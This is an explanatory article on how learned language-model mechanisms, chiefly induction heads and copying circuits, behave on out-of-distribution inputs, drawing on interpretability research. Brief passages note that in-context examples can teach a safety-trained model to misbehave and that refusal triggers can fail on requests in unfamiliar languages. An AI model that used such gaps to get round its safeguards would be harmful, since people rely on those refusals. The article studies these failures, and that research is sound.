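# Learned mechanisms that keep running on inputs far outside the training data

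## What it means for a mechanism to run on unfamiliar input

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. The trained model contains procedures that nobody designed, such as copying a sequence that has already appeared or refusing a dangerous request. These procedures developed on a limited range of text. A model's training distribution is the range of inputs it was trained on and how often each kind appeared. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is very unlikely under the training distribution or absent from it. Users can type anything, so a deployed model will receive OOD inputs, and some of its safeguards are learned procedures.

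### From text to prediction

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, which the language model processes as single items. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for this kind of work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It receives the unfinished text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" as nine tokens: "The", " cat", " sat", " on", " the", " mat", ".", " The", " cat". Most tokens include the space in front of the word, so the opening "The" and the later " The" are different vocabulary entries.

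Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new symbol. From a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it learns "low" and a word-final "er", and it then splits the unseen word "lower" into those two pieces. The split can also depend on whether a space precedes the word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of " Ralph", which may be one token with the space but becomes "R" and "alph" without it. Merging can also leave entries in the vocabulary that never occur alone in the training text. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch found one in their data,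 "safeguar", because every instance had merged into "safeguard".

Each token has an embedding, a learned vector that represents it inside the model. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, and feed-forward blocks transform the vector at a single position. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry, then turns the logits into probabilities. If " cat sat" appeared earlier in the text, " sat" is a likely next token after a second " cat".

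Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what one attention head adds at position i as a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and aᵢⱼ is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. The learned matrix W_QK sets these shares by comparing the vector at i with the vector at each j. Another learned matrix, W_OV, determines what the head writes. Where a head attends is therefore separate from what it writes, and Elhage and colleagues treat the two as circuits that can be studied independently.

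### Unfamiliar to which stage, and in what respect

Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Instruction tuning continues training on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. Safety training then teaches the model which requests to refuse. An input can resemble the data from one stage and still be far outside the data from another. A request in Welsh resembles a fair amount of pretraining text, but safety training may have included almost no Welsh. The markers that open a user's turn in a chat appear in every instruction-tuning example but almost never on the web.

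Which property of the input has changed also matters. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that learned a rule from data in which particular tokens tended to fill particular roles. The test prompts used familiar tokens but reversed their roles. Models with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed when each token had always filled the same role in training. Models with larger vocabularies passed no matter how consistent the pairing had been. Their more varied training had produced a rule that did not depend on the identity of the tokens.

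Some papers use "out-of-distribution" for inputs that are only mildly unfamiliar. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applies the label to sentence-completion prompts with new places and objects, such as "airport" and "key". On these prompts, the logit difference in favor of the right answer fell only slightly, from 3.73 to 3.47. But the words are new only relative to the prompts used in the paper's own analysis. Any web-text pretraining set contains "airport" many thousands of times, so the result doesn't show how a model would handle random tokens or broken words.

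### Trigger conditions, actions and four outcomes

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the parts of a system, their causal interactions, and how they are organised to produce the behaviour. In a language model, a mechanism is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable procedure. It has a trigger condition, which is the internal feature of an input that sets it off, and an action, which is what it then does to the output. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. In the cat sentence, its trigger condition is the match between the two " cat" tokens, and its action is to raise the logit of " sat".

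The division between where an attention head looks and what it writes causes errors even on ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues found heads in a very small model that look back at "keep" from words such as "in" and "at", and raise the probability of words that complete a phrase with it. If one such head promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what it writes depends only on "keep", not on the word it looked back from.

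On OOD input the two halves can fail separately, which leaves four possible outcomes. The induction head can illustrate all of them.

- It fires and works. Replace each word with a random token but keep the repetition, and the head still finds the match and copies what followed.
- It fires wrongly. In a list of random strings where one string happens to recur, the match is real, but whatever followed the string the first time is no guide to what follows now.
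- It fails to fire. Suppose an odd split turns the last " cat" into " c" and "at". A head that compares whole tokens finds no earlier match, although any reader sees the same word. (Some heads partly bridge such gaps: Elhage and colleagues saw heads look back from "R" to " Ralph" and predict "alph".)
- It fires and its action is damaged. The head looks at the right place, but training barely touched the embedding of the token there, so the head promotes something else.

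The last three cases can look identical from outside because the model gives a bad answer in each, but they need different fixes. For example, a refusal that is never triggered needs a broader trigger condition, while one that is triggered but comes out garbled needs a repair at a later step.

### Three senses of "unchanged"

Researchers often report that a mechanism is unchanged on new input, by which they may mean that the same components are active, that those components do the same computation, or that the output is the same.

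Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a case where the components stay the same but the output changes. They studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work by Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced this answer to a circuit, a subset of the model's components and the connections between them, that finds the names, suppresses the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Nainani and colleagues then inserted the sentence "Mary was happy" in the middle, so both names occur twice and the rule no longer selects either one. In another version, they added a third "Mary".

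A new search for the responsible circuit on the altered prompts found all 26 of the original components and all 110 original connections, plus 10 new connections for the second "Mary" and 10 more for the third. But the logit of "Mary" led that of "John" by less: 3.48 on the original prompts, 2.12 with one extra "Mary" and 1.23 with two. Between the two names alone, these leads give "Mary" probabilities of roughly 97%, 89% and 77%. The circuit was intact, but the heads that suppress repeated names were now also receiving information about the repeated "Mary", so they suppressed the right answer along with the wrong one.

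Conversely, the list of components can change while the computation stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) on a pure copying task, using tokens from four bands of rarity in the pretraining text. An automated search found different circuits for different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of the connections that appeared in either. But two circuits from separate searches within the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference was noise in the search. Connections that the search had selected for just one band improved copying in the other bands 81% to 97% as much as in their own, and in the four larger models a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Those four models copied correctly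 at least 92.9% of the time in every band, while the smallest did so 30% of the time on the rarest band and 67% on the most common. All the tokens in the main comparison were ordinary lower-case words, so this is evidence about rarity but doesn't extend to tokens that the models were hardly trained on.

Whether a mechanism carries over to new input has to be tested for each task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and checked whether a circuit found on one variant could account for the model's behaviour on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. One circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts, where 1 means full recovery of the model's behaviour,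 but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item. Copying may be unusually stable, since all nine pairs transferred in both directions when the task was completing repeated sequences.

Getting the same output is weak evidence that the same mechanism produced it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that follows natural text with repetition that examples in the prompt set up, and traced the same behaviour to different mechanisms that can compete, overlap or back each other up.

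### How researchers test a mechanism

Comparing outputs takes no special tools. To see whether the same components are active, researchers usually begin with attention patterns, which record how much each position attends to every other. These patterns are easy to collect, but researchers can read too much into them. A head may put most of its attention on a position and still move almost nothing from it, because the vector it takes from there is tiny. Millière and Buckner argue that attention patterns alone are far too weak to support strong conclusions about how information flows, and that researchers have to intervene in the model.

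Ablation, the simplest intervention, removes a component or switches it off to see what depended on it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, ablated the attention heads that copy single tokens and found that models then paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. A second set of heads, which copies whole words by meaning, was still active. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used a more selective version. They ran the model once and saved every attention pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all attention patterns fixed to their saved values. Later heads therefore attended to the same positions as before, and only the content they moved could change.

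Ablation can give misleading results. Setting an activation to zero may push the model into an internal state that no real text produces, as Ferrando and colleagues warn, and other components sometimes compensate for the missing one. A subtler problem arose when Nainani and colleagues kept only the original circuit and replaced everything outside it with average activations. The circuit beat the full model on the altered prompts, with leads of 2.72 and 3.17 against the model's 2.12 and 1.23. This happened because the ablation had cut the route by which the repeated "Mary" reached the suppressing heads, which removed the difficulty under study.

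Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, is the better test of whether two inputs receive the same computation. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, runs it on the same sentence about Germany, and then repeats the Germany run with one component's activation replaced by the one from the France run. If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carried information that the model uses. For the cat sentence, the second run could end in "The dog", so that there is nothing to match, and the researcher would test which stored activations restore " sat". Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly swapped activations between rare-token and common-token inputs and found them interchangeable.

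Another method adds a direction to the residual stream. Researchers average the activations on two sets of prompts, such as requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers, and subtract the second average from the first. They then add a multiple of the difference while the model processes a new input, which bypasses the trigger condition. If a model answers a harmful request in an unusual language but refuses once the direction is added, the action was intact and the trigger condition had failed. Researchers have to choose the multiple carefully, because a large enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt the output.

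### Why the inputs are so often random

"The cat sat on the mat" is a poor test sentence because it is a stock phrase, so a model could produce " sat" from memorised text without using the earlier sentence. Repeating a sequence of random tokens rules out that explanation, because the model could not have learned from its training text which token comes next. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives this as one reason for choosing such prompts, and Elhage and colleagues called repeated random tokens probably the hardest possible test of an induction head.

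A prompt that repeats a random sequence of tokens is unfamiliar only in the order of those tokens, since repetition is common in pretraining text. Elhage and colleagues say that induction heads cope with very different distributions as long as a sequence that has repeated is likely to recur. A good score under the scoring procedure of Olsson and colleagues is strong evidence that the trigger condition does not depend on particular words. Because the procedure leaves out the least common tokens in the vocabulary, the score provides very little evidence about inputs whose tokens the model barely learned.

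## Copying repeated sequences of random tokens

If a prompt contains a few dozen random tokens and then starts the same sequence again, most language models will continue it, mainly because of their induction heads. An induction head relies on information that another attention head writes in an earlier layer, so this copying takes at least two steps.

### The circuit step by step

In the random token sequence A B C D A, the last token repeats the first, so if the sequence is starting again, B should come next. The embedding of B holds information only about B, so nothing at that position yet indicates that A came before it.

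A previous-token head in an early layer adds the missing information. At each position, it attends to the previous position and writes a record of the token there into the residual stream. The position of B then also encodes that A came just before it, the position of C encodes that B came just before it, and so on.

In a later layer, the induction head at the final A compares the current token with the record at each position and produces a score. The model turns scores into shares of attention by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With invented scores, the result might be:

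| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Match with A | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.6% |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 96.3% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.6% |
| 4 | D | C | 1 | 1.8% |
| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.6% |

(Position 4 scores 1 because, in this example, the embedding of C happens to resemble that of A a little.)

Finally, the head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. If full attention adds 14 to a token's logit, B gains 0.963 × 14, or about 13.5. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens whose logits are otherwise all zero, that gives B a probability of about 93%.

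Olsson and colleagues point out that the token at the attended position has almost no influence on where the head attends. The head's attention therefore depends on how well the circuit can match A, and its copying depends on how well the circuit can promote B.

An ordinary model with a single layer can't build this circuit, because it has no earlier layer to write the record. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. Each position offers a vector for matching, called a key, and they mixed the key at position j with the one before it:

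new key at j = w × (key at j) + (1 − w) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns the weight w in training. With this change, a one-layer model abruptly got better at using its context, as deeper models do early in training, whereas a one-layer model without the change never did. This is good evidence that the record of the previous token was what the one-layer model lacked.

GPT-2 seems to have a second way to copy repeated sequences. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there. Two models can therefore copy equally well with different circuits.

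### A definition that uses random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must have two properties:

- **Prefix matching.** The head attends back to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
- **Copying.** The head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that lands on the expected token. Prefix matching corresponds to the trigger condition, and copying corresponds to the action. Even in a fully trained model, a head can match prefixes without copying. In models with more than 16 layers, the same researchers found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had a negative copying score. These heads find the repeated pattern and then make its continuation less likely.

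The paper describes induction heads as carrying out a simple algorithm rather than looking up memorised phrases, and says the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". This claim follows partly from the definition, since a head counts as an induction head only if it copies repeated sequences of random tokens. The discovery was that such heads formed in every model with more than one layer that the team examined, up to 13 billion parameters, and that they also matter on ordinary text.

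The evidence for induction heads' role on ordinary text is stronger for small models than for larger ones. Models usually predict later tokens in a document better than earlier ones because they have more context to draw on. The researchers measured this benefit as the difference in loss (a measure of prediction error) between the 500th token and the 50th. In their small models, induction heads formed between about 1 and 3 billion tokens of training, and the benefit rose sharply in the same period. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the benefit. For the larger models, the evidence is mostly that the heads form and the benefit rises at the same time.

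### Learning the rule from 64 symbols

A pretrained model has processed so much text that it is hard to say what counts as new to it. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) avoided this problem by training very small models on artificial data. They drew symbols from a vocabulary of 64 according to a power law, so a few symbols were very common and most were rare. Each training sequence was 64 symbols long and contained a random segment of 10 to 19 symbols that appeared twice, with random symbols around both copies.

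Unlike in the training data, all 64 symbols were equally likely in the test sequences, and the repeated segment was 25 symbols long, longer than any in training. The researchers compared a model with two attention layers, one head in each, against a model with one layer.

Both models began by learning which symbols were common and predicting those. This lowered their error on sequences like the training data but didn't help on the test sequences, where no symbol was more common than another. The one-layer model never got further. At around step 2,000, the two-layer model's error dropped abruptly on both kinds of sequence. Its final error was lower on the test sequences, which the researchers attribute to the longer segment giving a stronger signal.

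Measurements inside the two-layer model show its heads doing the two jobs that the circuit requires. The first-layer head attended to the previous position even when the input was completely random, so it was responding to position rather than content. The second-layer head matched tokens. The error fell at the same training step that the first layer's write directions aligned with the second layer's read directions. Before then, the record of the previous token was in a form that the second-layer head couldn't use.

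The model learned this rule only if the training data were varied enough. In another version of the experiment, Song and colleagues drew every repeated segment from a fixed pool. With fewer than 740 segments in the pool, the model failed to learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, and with a small enough pool it memorised the segments instead. A memorising model also does well on sequences like its training data, so only a test on unfamiliar sequences would have distinguished it from a model that had learned the rule.

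The experiment shows that a copying rule can keep working when symbol frequencies change. But all 64 symbols appeared in training, and frequently compared with tokens in a real vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't test whether the rule works on symbols the model barely learned.

Song and colleagues also looked for the same arrangement in pretrained models, including GPT-2 and several models of about 7 billion parameters. Swapping the matching matrices (W_QK) among induction heads in different layers changed the probability of correct copying only mildly, but replacing them with matrices from unrelated heads reduced it a lot. The induction heads in a large model therefore seem to read the record of the previous token from a shared, fairly small part of the residual stream. Copying got much worse when they removed that part from the attention calculation, but only slightly worse when they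 removed everything else.

The researchers then removed 50 induction heads from each of several models. Accuracy barely changed on ordinary prompts about people's names or the categories of objects. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names or categories, which requires continuing a more abstract pattern, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy far more than removing 50 random heads did. The researchers suggest that the models can answer the ordinary prompts from memorised knowledge, but not the unfamiliar ones.

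Arithmetic word problems were an exception to this pattern, because they depended on induction heads both in their original form and when rewritten with random numbers and with symbols in place of names. Removing 250 induction heads from Llama-2-70B cut accuracy from 59% to 1% on the original problems and from 87% to 10% on the rewritten ones. Removing 250 random heads left accuracy at 50% and 76%, respectively. Written-out solutions reuse earlier results, so the model probably needs to copy those results whether or not the problem looks familiar.

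### Two routes for copying

A person can copy a sentence letter by letter, or read each phrase, remember its meaning and write it out. Only copying letter by letter works on a string of random letters. Feucht and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

To find the heads, they used activation patching on prompts made mostly of random tokens. For concept-copying heads, they put a name or phrase of several tokens after the random ones, then repeated the sequence. They took each head's output just before the phrase was due to reappear and inserted it into a run where there was nothing to copy. If this raised the probability of the phrase's second token, which was still two steps away, the head was probably copying the whole phrase. For token-copying heads, they replaced the phrase with random tokens and measured the probability of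 the next token.

The token-copying heads and the concept-copying heads overlapped very little, and they attended to different tokens. Suppose a model is copying the phrase "the windowpane" and its tokenizer splits the last word into "window", "p" and "ane". After "the", the token-copying heads attend to "window", which is the next token to write. The concept-copying heads attend to "ane", because models tend to gather the meaning of a word at its last token.

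The researchers then gave the models numbered lists to repeat or translate, and ablated selected heads by replacing their output with its average over many documents. With its token-copying heads ablated, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense tokens but could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Ablating the concept-copying heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since either set of heads can do it. With 32 of its token-copying heads ablated, Llama-3-8B paraphrased code, rewriting a short Python loop as a single line that did the same thing.

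Random tokens are therefore useful for testing the verbatim route, because the model can't fall back on another route to copy them. If the verbatim route were damaged, a test on random tokens would show it, but tests on ordinary English might not.

The two routes were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9B, where ablating the token-copying heads also impaired performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks. Feucht and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so its routes may not have fully separated.

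The random sequences were made by shuffling the tokens of real documents, rather than drawing from the whole vocabulary, to avoid tokens that the models had barely learned.

### Gaps, short matches and rare tokens

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested whether the copying rule holds for any A and B. They used ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and four Llama models. In the basic task, a run of random tokens is followed by a target token, then some unrelated random tokens, then the same run again. The model is right if its top prediction for the next token is the target. Unless stated otherwise, the tokens were common whole words.

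They also made the task harder in several ways. In the gap version, random tokens interrupt the run, and these tokens differ between its two appearances. In the word-index task, the prompt shows short lists, each followed by the token from a certain place in the list, and the model must do the same for a new list. In the word-content task, the model must output one of two labels depending on which token a list contains, with irrelevant tokens as distractors. This selection of results gives the percentage correct over 1,000 prompts:

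| Task | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long run, no gap | 4.0 | 55.4 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Long run, gap of 5 | 0.6 | 17.9 | 64.9 | 86.5 | 84.4 | 97.3 |
| Long run, gap of 10 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 45.2 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Run of a single token | 2.1 | 7.8 | 69.4 | 53.6 | 82.2 | 92.0 |
| Word index, last of 4 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 62.6 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 99.1 |
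| Word index, second of 4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Word content, no distractors | 25.5 | 55.2 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Word content, 10 distractors | 18.6 | 37.1 | 65.7 | 60.5 | 66.9 | 71.8 |

Every Pythia model above 400 million parameters was close to perfect on long, uninterrupted runs. Niu and colleagues conclude that copying is a general ability and not memorisation. But the model size at which the ability appears depends on the test. Pythia-160M succeeded on only about half of these prompts, although it copied reliably in the experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues.

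When ten random tokens interrupted the run, Pythia-12B's score fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. But the token just before the target was the same with or without the interruption, so the rule [A][B] ... [A] → [B] still gave the right answer. A run of a single repeated token is an even simpler case of the rule, but the model scored only 82.2% on it. If the circuit just looked up the last occurrence of the current token, neither change should have mattered much.

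The likely explanation is that these models match on several recent tokens at once, which the definition of prefix matching allows. Ten matching tokens in a row are much stronger evidence that a sequence is repeating than a single match, which is often a coincidence in ordinary text. For example, the word "the" may occur fifty times on a page with a different word after it each time. Training on such text would therefore favor circuits that respond weakly to a single match.

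Later training can change this response too. Llama-3.1-8B copied correctly after a single matching token in 92.0% of prompts, but its instruction-tuned version did so in only 39.6%. Both versions scored 100% on long runs, so a test using only long runs would have missed the difference. Instruction tuning seems to have left the copying ability intact while making the model less likely to use it after a short match.

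On the word-index task, larger models were good at the last item in a list and fairly good at the first, but poor at the items in between. Literal copying cannot solve this task because the new list contains different tokens from the examples, so there is no earlier match for the answer.

Niu and colleagues then varied the tokens by dividing the vocabulary into blocks of 1,000 and building each copying prompt from a single block. Byte-pair encoding adds the most frequent combinations first, so tokens with higher index numbers are probably rarer. Accuracy fell as the index rose, with correlations of −0.70 for Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B and −0.76 for Pythia-12B. They take this as a direct refutation of the "regardless of what A and B are" claim.

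The correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, but not how far. A model that dropped steadily from 99% to 97% could have the same correlation as one that dropped from 99% to 50%. The index is also only a rough measure of frequency, because developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. The type of token probably matters as well as its frequency. In the same paper, the models copied common whole words more accurately (98.6% to 99.9%) than tokens from any block of the vocabulary. That includes the block with the lowest indices, which contains single characters and very short fragments, many of them extremely common. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who used only lower-case words, found a much milder effect of rarity in all but the smallest model.

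Even so, one would expect rarity to have an effect, given how the circuit works. The trigger condition needs an embedding of A distinct enough to match only itself, and the action needs a reliable link from the embedding of B to the logit of B. Training improves both a little each time the token appears. If A is rare and its match score is 2, rather than 5 as in the earlier example, position 2 still receives the most attention, but its share falls from 96% to 56%. The logit of B rises by 7.9 instead of 13.5, and its probability drops from 93% to about 5%. The circuit still promotes the right token, but too weakly to compete with any other token that the rest of the model promotes.

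The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Olsson and colleagues describe the procedure that certain heads carry out, while Niu and colleagues measure the whole model's final output. A general rule can run on every token and still give better results for tokens that the model learned well. Since the tokens in the prompts were all similarly rare, the results can't show whether rarity impairs the trigger condition or the action more. Making only A or only B rare could test this. Glitch tokens, which a model hardly trained on, are the extreme case of this dependence on training.

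The effect weakened with training in Pythia but did not disappear. The correlation between index and accuracy had a strength of about 0.95 when copying first appeared, at around step 1,000 of 143,000. It fell to about 0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there for the rest of training. The difference between common and rare tokens was similar in all the models large enough to copy. Two tasks that combine copying a pattern with stored knowledge developed differently. The ability to translate single words from a few examples grew gradually throughout training, while the ability to swap the capitals of two countries when instructed fluctuated.

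Niu and colleagues argue that these limits matter for safety. In their view, learning from a prompt remains tied to the statistics of the training data, and they conjecture that this limits the abilities a model can acquire from its context. They present this as a correction to a warning by Olsson and colleagues about "a surprising and unwanted off-distribution generalization". They read the warning as a remark about literal copying, but it concerns in-context learning in general. The conjecture also goes well beyond the evidence, since a decline on rare tokens is a poor guide to what a model can learn from a prompt in plain English. The decline also wouldn't hinder someone who wants to exploit copying, because they can choose common tokens.

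### Longer sequences and a dedicated copying component

The runs in these experiments were at most about 20 tokens long. Godey and Artzi (2026) tested much longer ones in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of educational web text, then gave them a random sequence followed by an exact repeat, so that every token in the second half was predictable from the first.

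Their ordinary models got worse as the sequence grew. When 1,024 random tokens were followed by an exact repeat, the standard model had an average loss of 13.8 on the second half. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. A uniform guess over the vocabulary of 49,152 tokens would have scored 10.8, so the model did worse than guessing. A loss of 13.8 corresponds to a probability of about one in a million for the right token, which means that the model concentrated its probability on wrong tokens. The 2,048-token prompt was half as long as the model's training sequences, so length alone did not make it unfamiliar.

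Some of the difficulty may come from the attention formula. In the earlier example, a position with a match score of 5 received 96% of the attention among five positions. Among 2,000 positions whose other scores are all zero, it would receive only about 7%. Longer sequences therefore require a larger gap between the matching position's score and the others. The random tokens also came from the whole vocabulary, including its rarest tokens, which makes this test harder than one built from common words.

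Godey and Artzi place the main problem at the output. An ordinary model has to produce tens of thousands of logits from a vector with far fewer dimensions (2,048 in this case). In training, the correction signal travels back through the same narrow layer, and in their measurements on a smaller model over 99% of its magnitude was lost there. Their remedy is a copying component that points to positions in the prompt. It gives each earlier position a weight, and the probability of copying a token is the total weight on the positions where that token occurs. The final prediction mixes this with the ordinary one:

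p(token) = (1 − λ) × p_ordinary(token) + λ × p_copied(token)

The mixing weight λ is c × (1 − s). The model raises c when copying is likely to be useful, and raises s when no position in the prompt is suitable.

With this component, models that could attend to the whole prompt predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. The component distributes its weights over positions with the same kind of formula as attention, so the dilution described above must be avoidable. The models also had fewer induction heads of their own, because the component did much of what those heads do. On a sequence of 128 tokens, they had 4, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

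Pointing to a position reproduces whatever token is there, so the mechanism's action no longer depends on how well the model learned to produce that token. The trigger condition still depends on learned vectors, so a token with a poor embedding could still be hard to match.

Two control experiments support the explanation about the output layer, although both measured prediction on ordinary text rather than copying of random sequences. In the first, the researchers let the component make predictions but blocked its training signal from reaching the rest of the model, and only about a quarter of the improvement remained. In the second, they trained models that read text byte by byte. These models had a vocabulary of 257 entries and therefore no narrow output layer, and the component did not improve their predictions.

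The benefit was larger on unfamiliar text. In a 135-million-parameter model trained only on English, the component improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 2% on English web text, 14% on Arabic and 22% on Mandarin Chinese. When a model has little relevant knowledge, the tokens already in the prompt are a better guide. But on prompts of 16,000 tokens, four times the training length, models with full attention failed to retrieve a number from the text, with or without the component.

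A component like this makes copying easier to predict, because researchers can read c and s directly at every step, whereas they have to infer an ordinary induction head's trigger condition from experiments. It may also make copying easier to misuse. Godey and Artzi warn that their models may reproduce sensitive or copyrighted material from a prompt more faithfully than ordinary models do.

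## Continuing patterns made of arbitrary symbols or many examples

To copy a repeated sequence, a model only has to find the right earlier token. When a prompt instead shows a few solved cases of a task followed by an unsolved one, the model has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to the new input. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Users can teach a model a new format this way, or teach a safety-trained model to misbehave.

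### The same rule in digits and in arbitrary tokens

The prompt below follows a rule that Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, use as an example. A comma separates input from output, and a semicolon separates cases:

2 7 4, 7 2; 9 1 5, 1 9; 6 0 7, 0 6; 3 8 2,

The rule is to swap the first two digits and drop the third, so the right continuation is 8 3. An induction head would get both digits wrong. The prompt ends in a comma, and the earlier commas were followed by 7, 1 and 0, so the head would promote those. Once the model has written 8, the head would match it to the 8 in "3 8 2" and promote 2. To get the digits right, the model has to infer which input position each one comes from.

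Now replace each digit with an arbitrary token, using the same token for the same digit throughout:

river Chev lamp, Chev river; ing +# 2010, +# ing; moss Ul Chev, Ul moss; tax falls river,

The answer is now "falls tax". A mechanism that responds only to positions would do equally well on both versions. Mirchandani and colleagues call this property token-mapping invariance.

Researchers tested whether text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, could continue patterns made of arbitrary symbols, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must produce the output for a new input. The researchers wrote the grids out row by row as digits, and the model solved 85 of 800 puzzles. When they replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, it solved 44 on average. They also created new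 sequence transformations by combining operations such as reversing, shifting and swapping. The model's accuracy on these was 75% with ordinary symbols and 58% with random ones.

The invariance was therefore only partial. Some of the loss on the grid puzzles may reflect memorisation, since the training data may have included them in their usual form, but memorisation can't explain the loss on the newly generated transformations. Another likely cause is that random draws from the whole vocabulary include many rare tokens, and Niu and colleagues found that models copy rare tokens less accurately.

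How the tokenizer splits the input also matters. If it turns "8686" into two tokens, "86" and "86", the model no longer receives the single digits that the rule rearranges. Mirchandani and colleagues blame this merging of digits for many models' near-zero scores on a version of the grid puzzles written without spaces.

### Newer models and longer inputs

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Six of its twelve datasets measure pattern learning, in which the model predicts something from many observations. In one, the prompt records games of rock-paper-scissors between two artificial players with randomly chosen habits, and the model estimates how likely each move is. In another, it predicts the next move of a particular chess player. The other six datasets measure state tracking, such as following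 balls under cups as someone swaps them. Each test uses familiar words and symbols but a new pattern, and the longest inputs are far longer than most training documents.

Although more observations should make a pattern easier to learn, strong models' scores on pattern learning rose at first and then fell as the input grew. Scores on finding a stated fact in the text stayed fairly steady. Across the whole benchmark, performance dropped by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, many of the frontier models barely beat simple baselines on pattern learning, especially in forecasting. Low scores on market forecasting are weak evidence of a defect because market movements may be close to unpredictable, but unpredictability doesn't explain why models do worse with more data.

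Base models, which have had only pretraining, generally did at least as well as versions with further training. The thinking versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B, which write out long reasoning before they answer, scored up to one standard deviation below their base models. The further-trained versions of Gemma 4 and Kimi Linear did slightly worse than their base models on shorter inputs but roughly matched them by 128,000 tokens. These comparisons average scores on pattern learning and state tracking.

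Part of the deficit comes from the limit on answer length. The thinking models had 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning and often used them all before giving an answer, but raising the limit to 32,000 brought little further improvement. In other cases, models settled on a false rule. In a market task with an input of 128,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B noticed that the answer in two examples was the last number in a list. It mistook this coincidence for the rule and applied it, ignoring the remaining examples, and answered wrongly.

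Yen and colleagues suggest that base models do better because they answer directly from their internal representations. Pretraining also rewards a model for continuing any pattern in a text, including apparent misspellings. Further training may change how readily a model continues such patterns, much as instruction tuning made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to copy after a single matching token.

### Patterns that models represent but don't use

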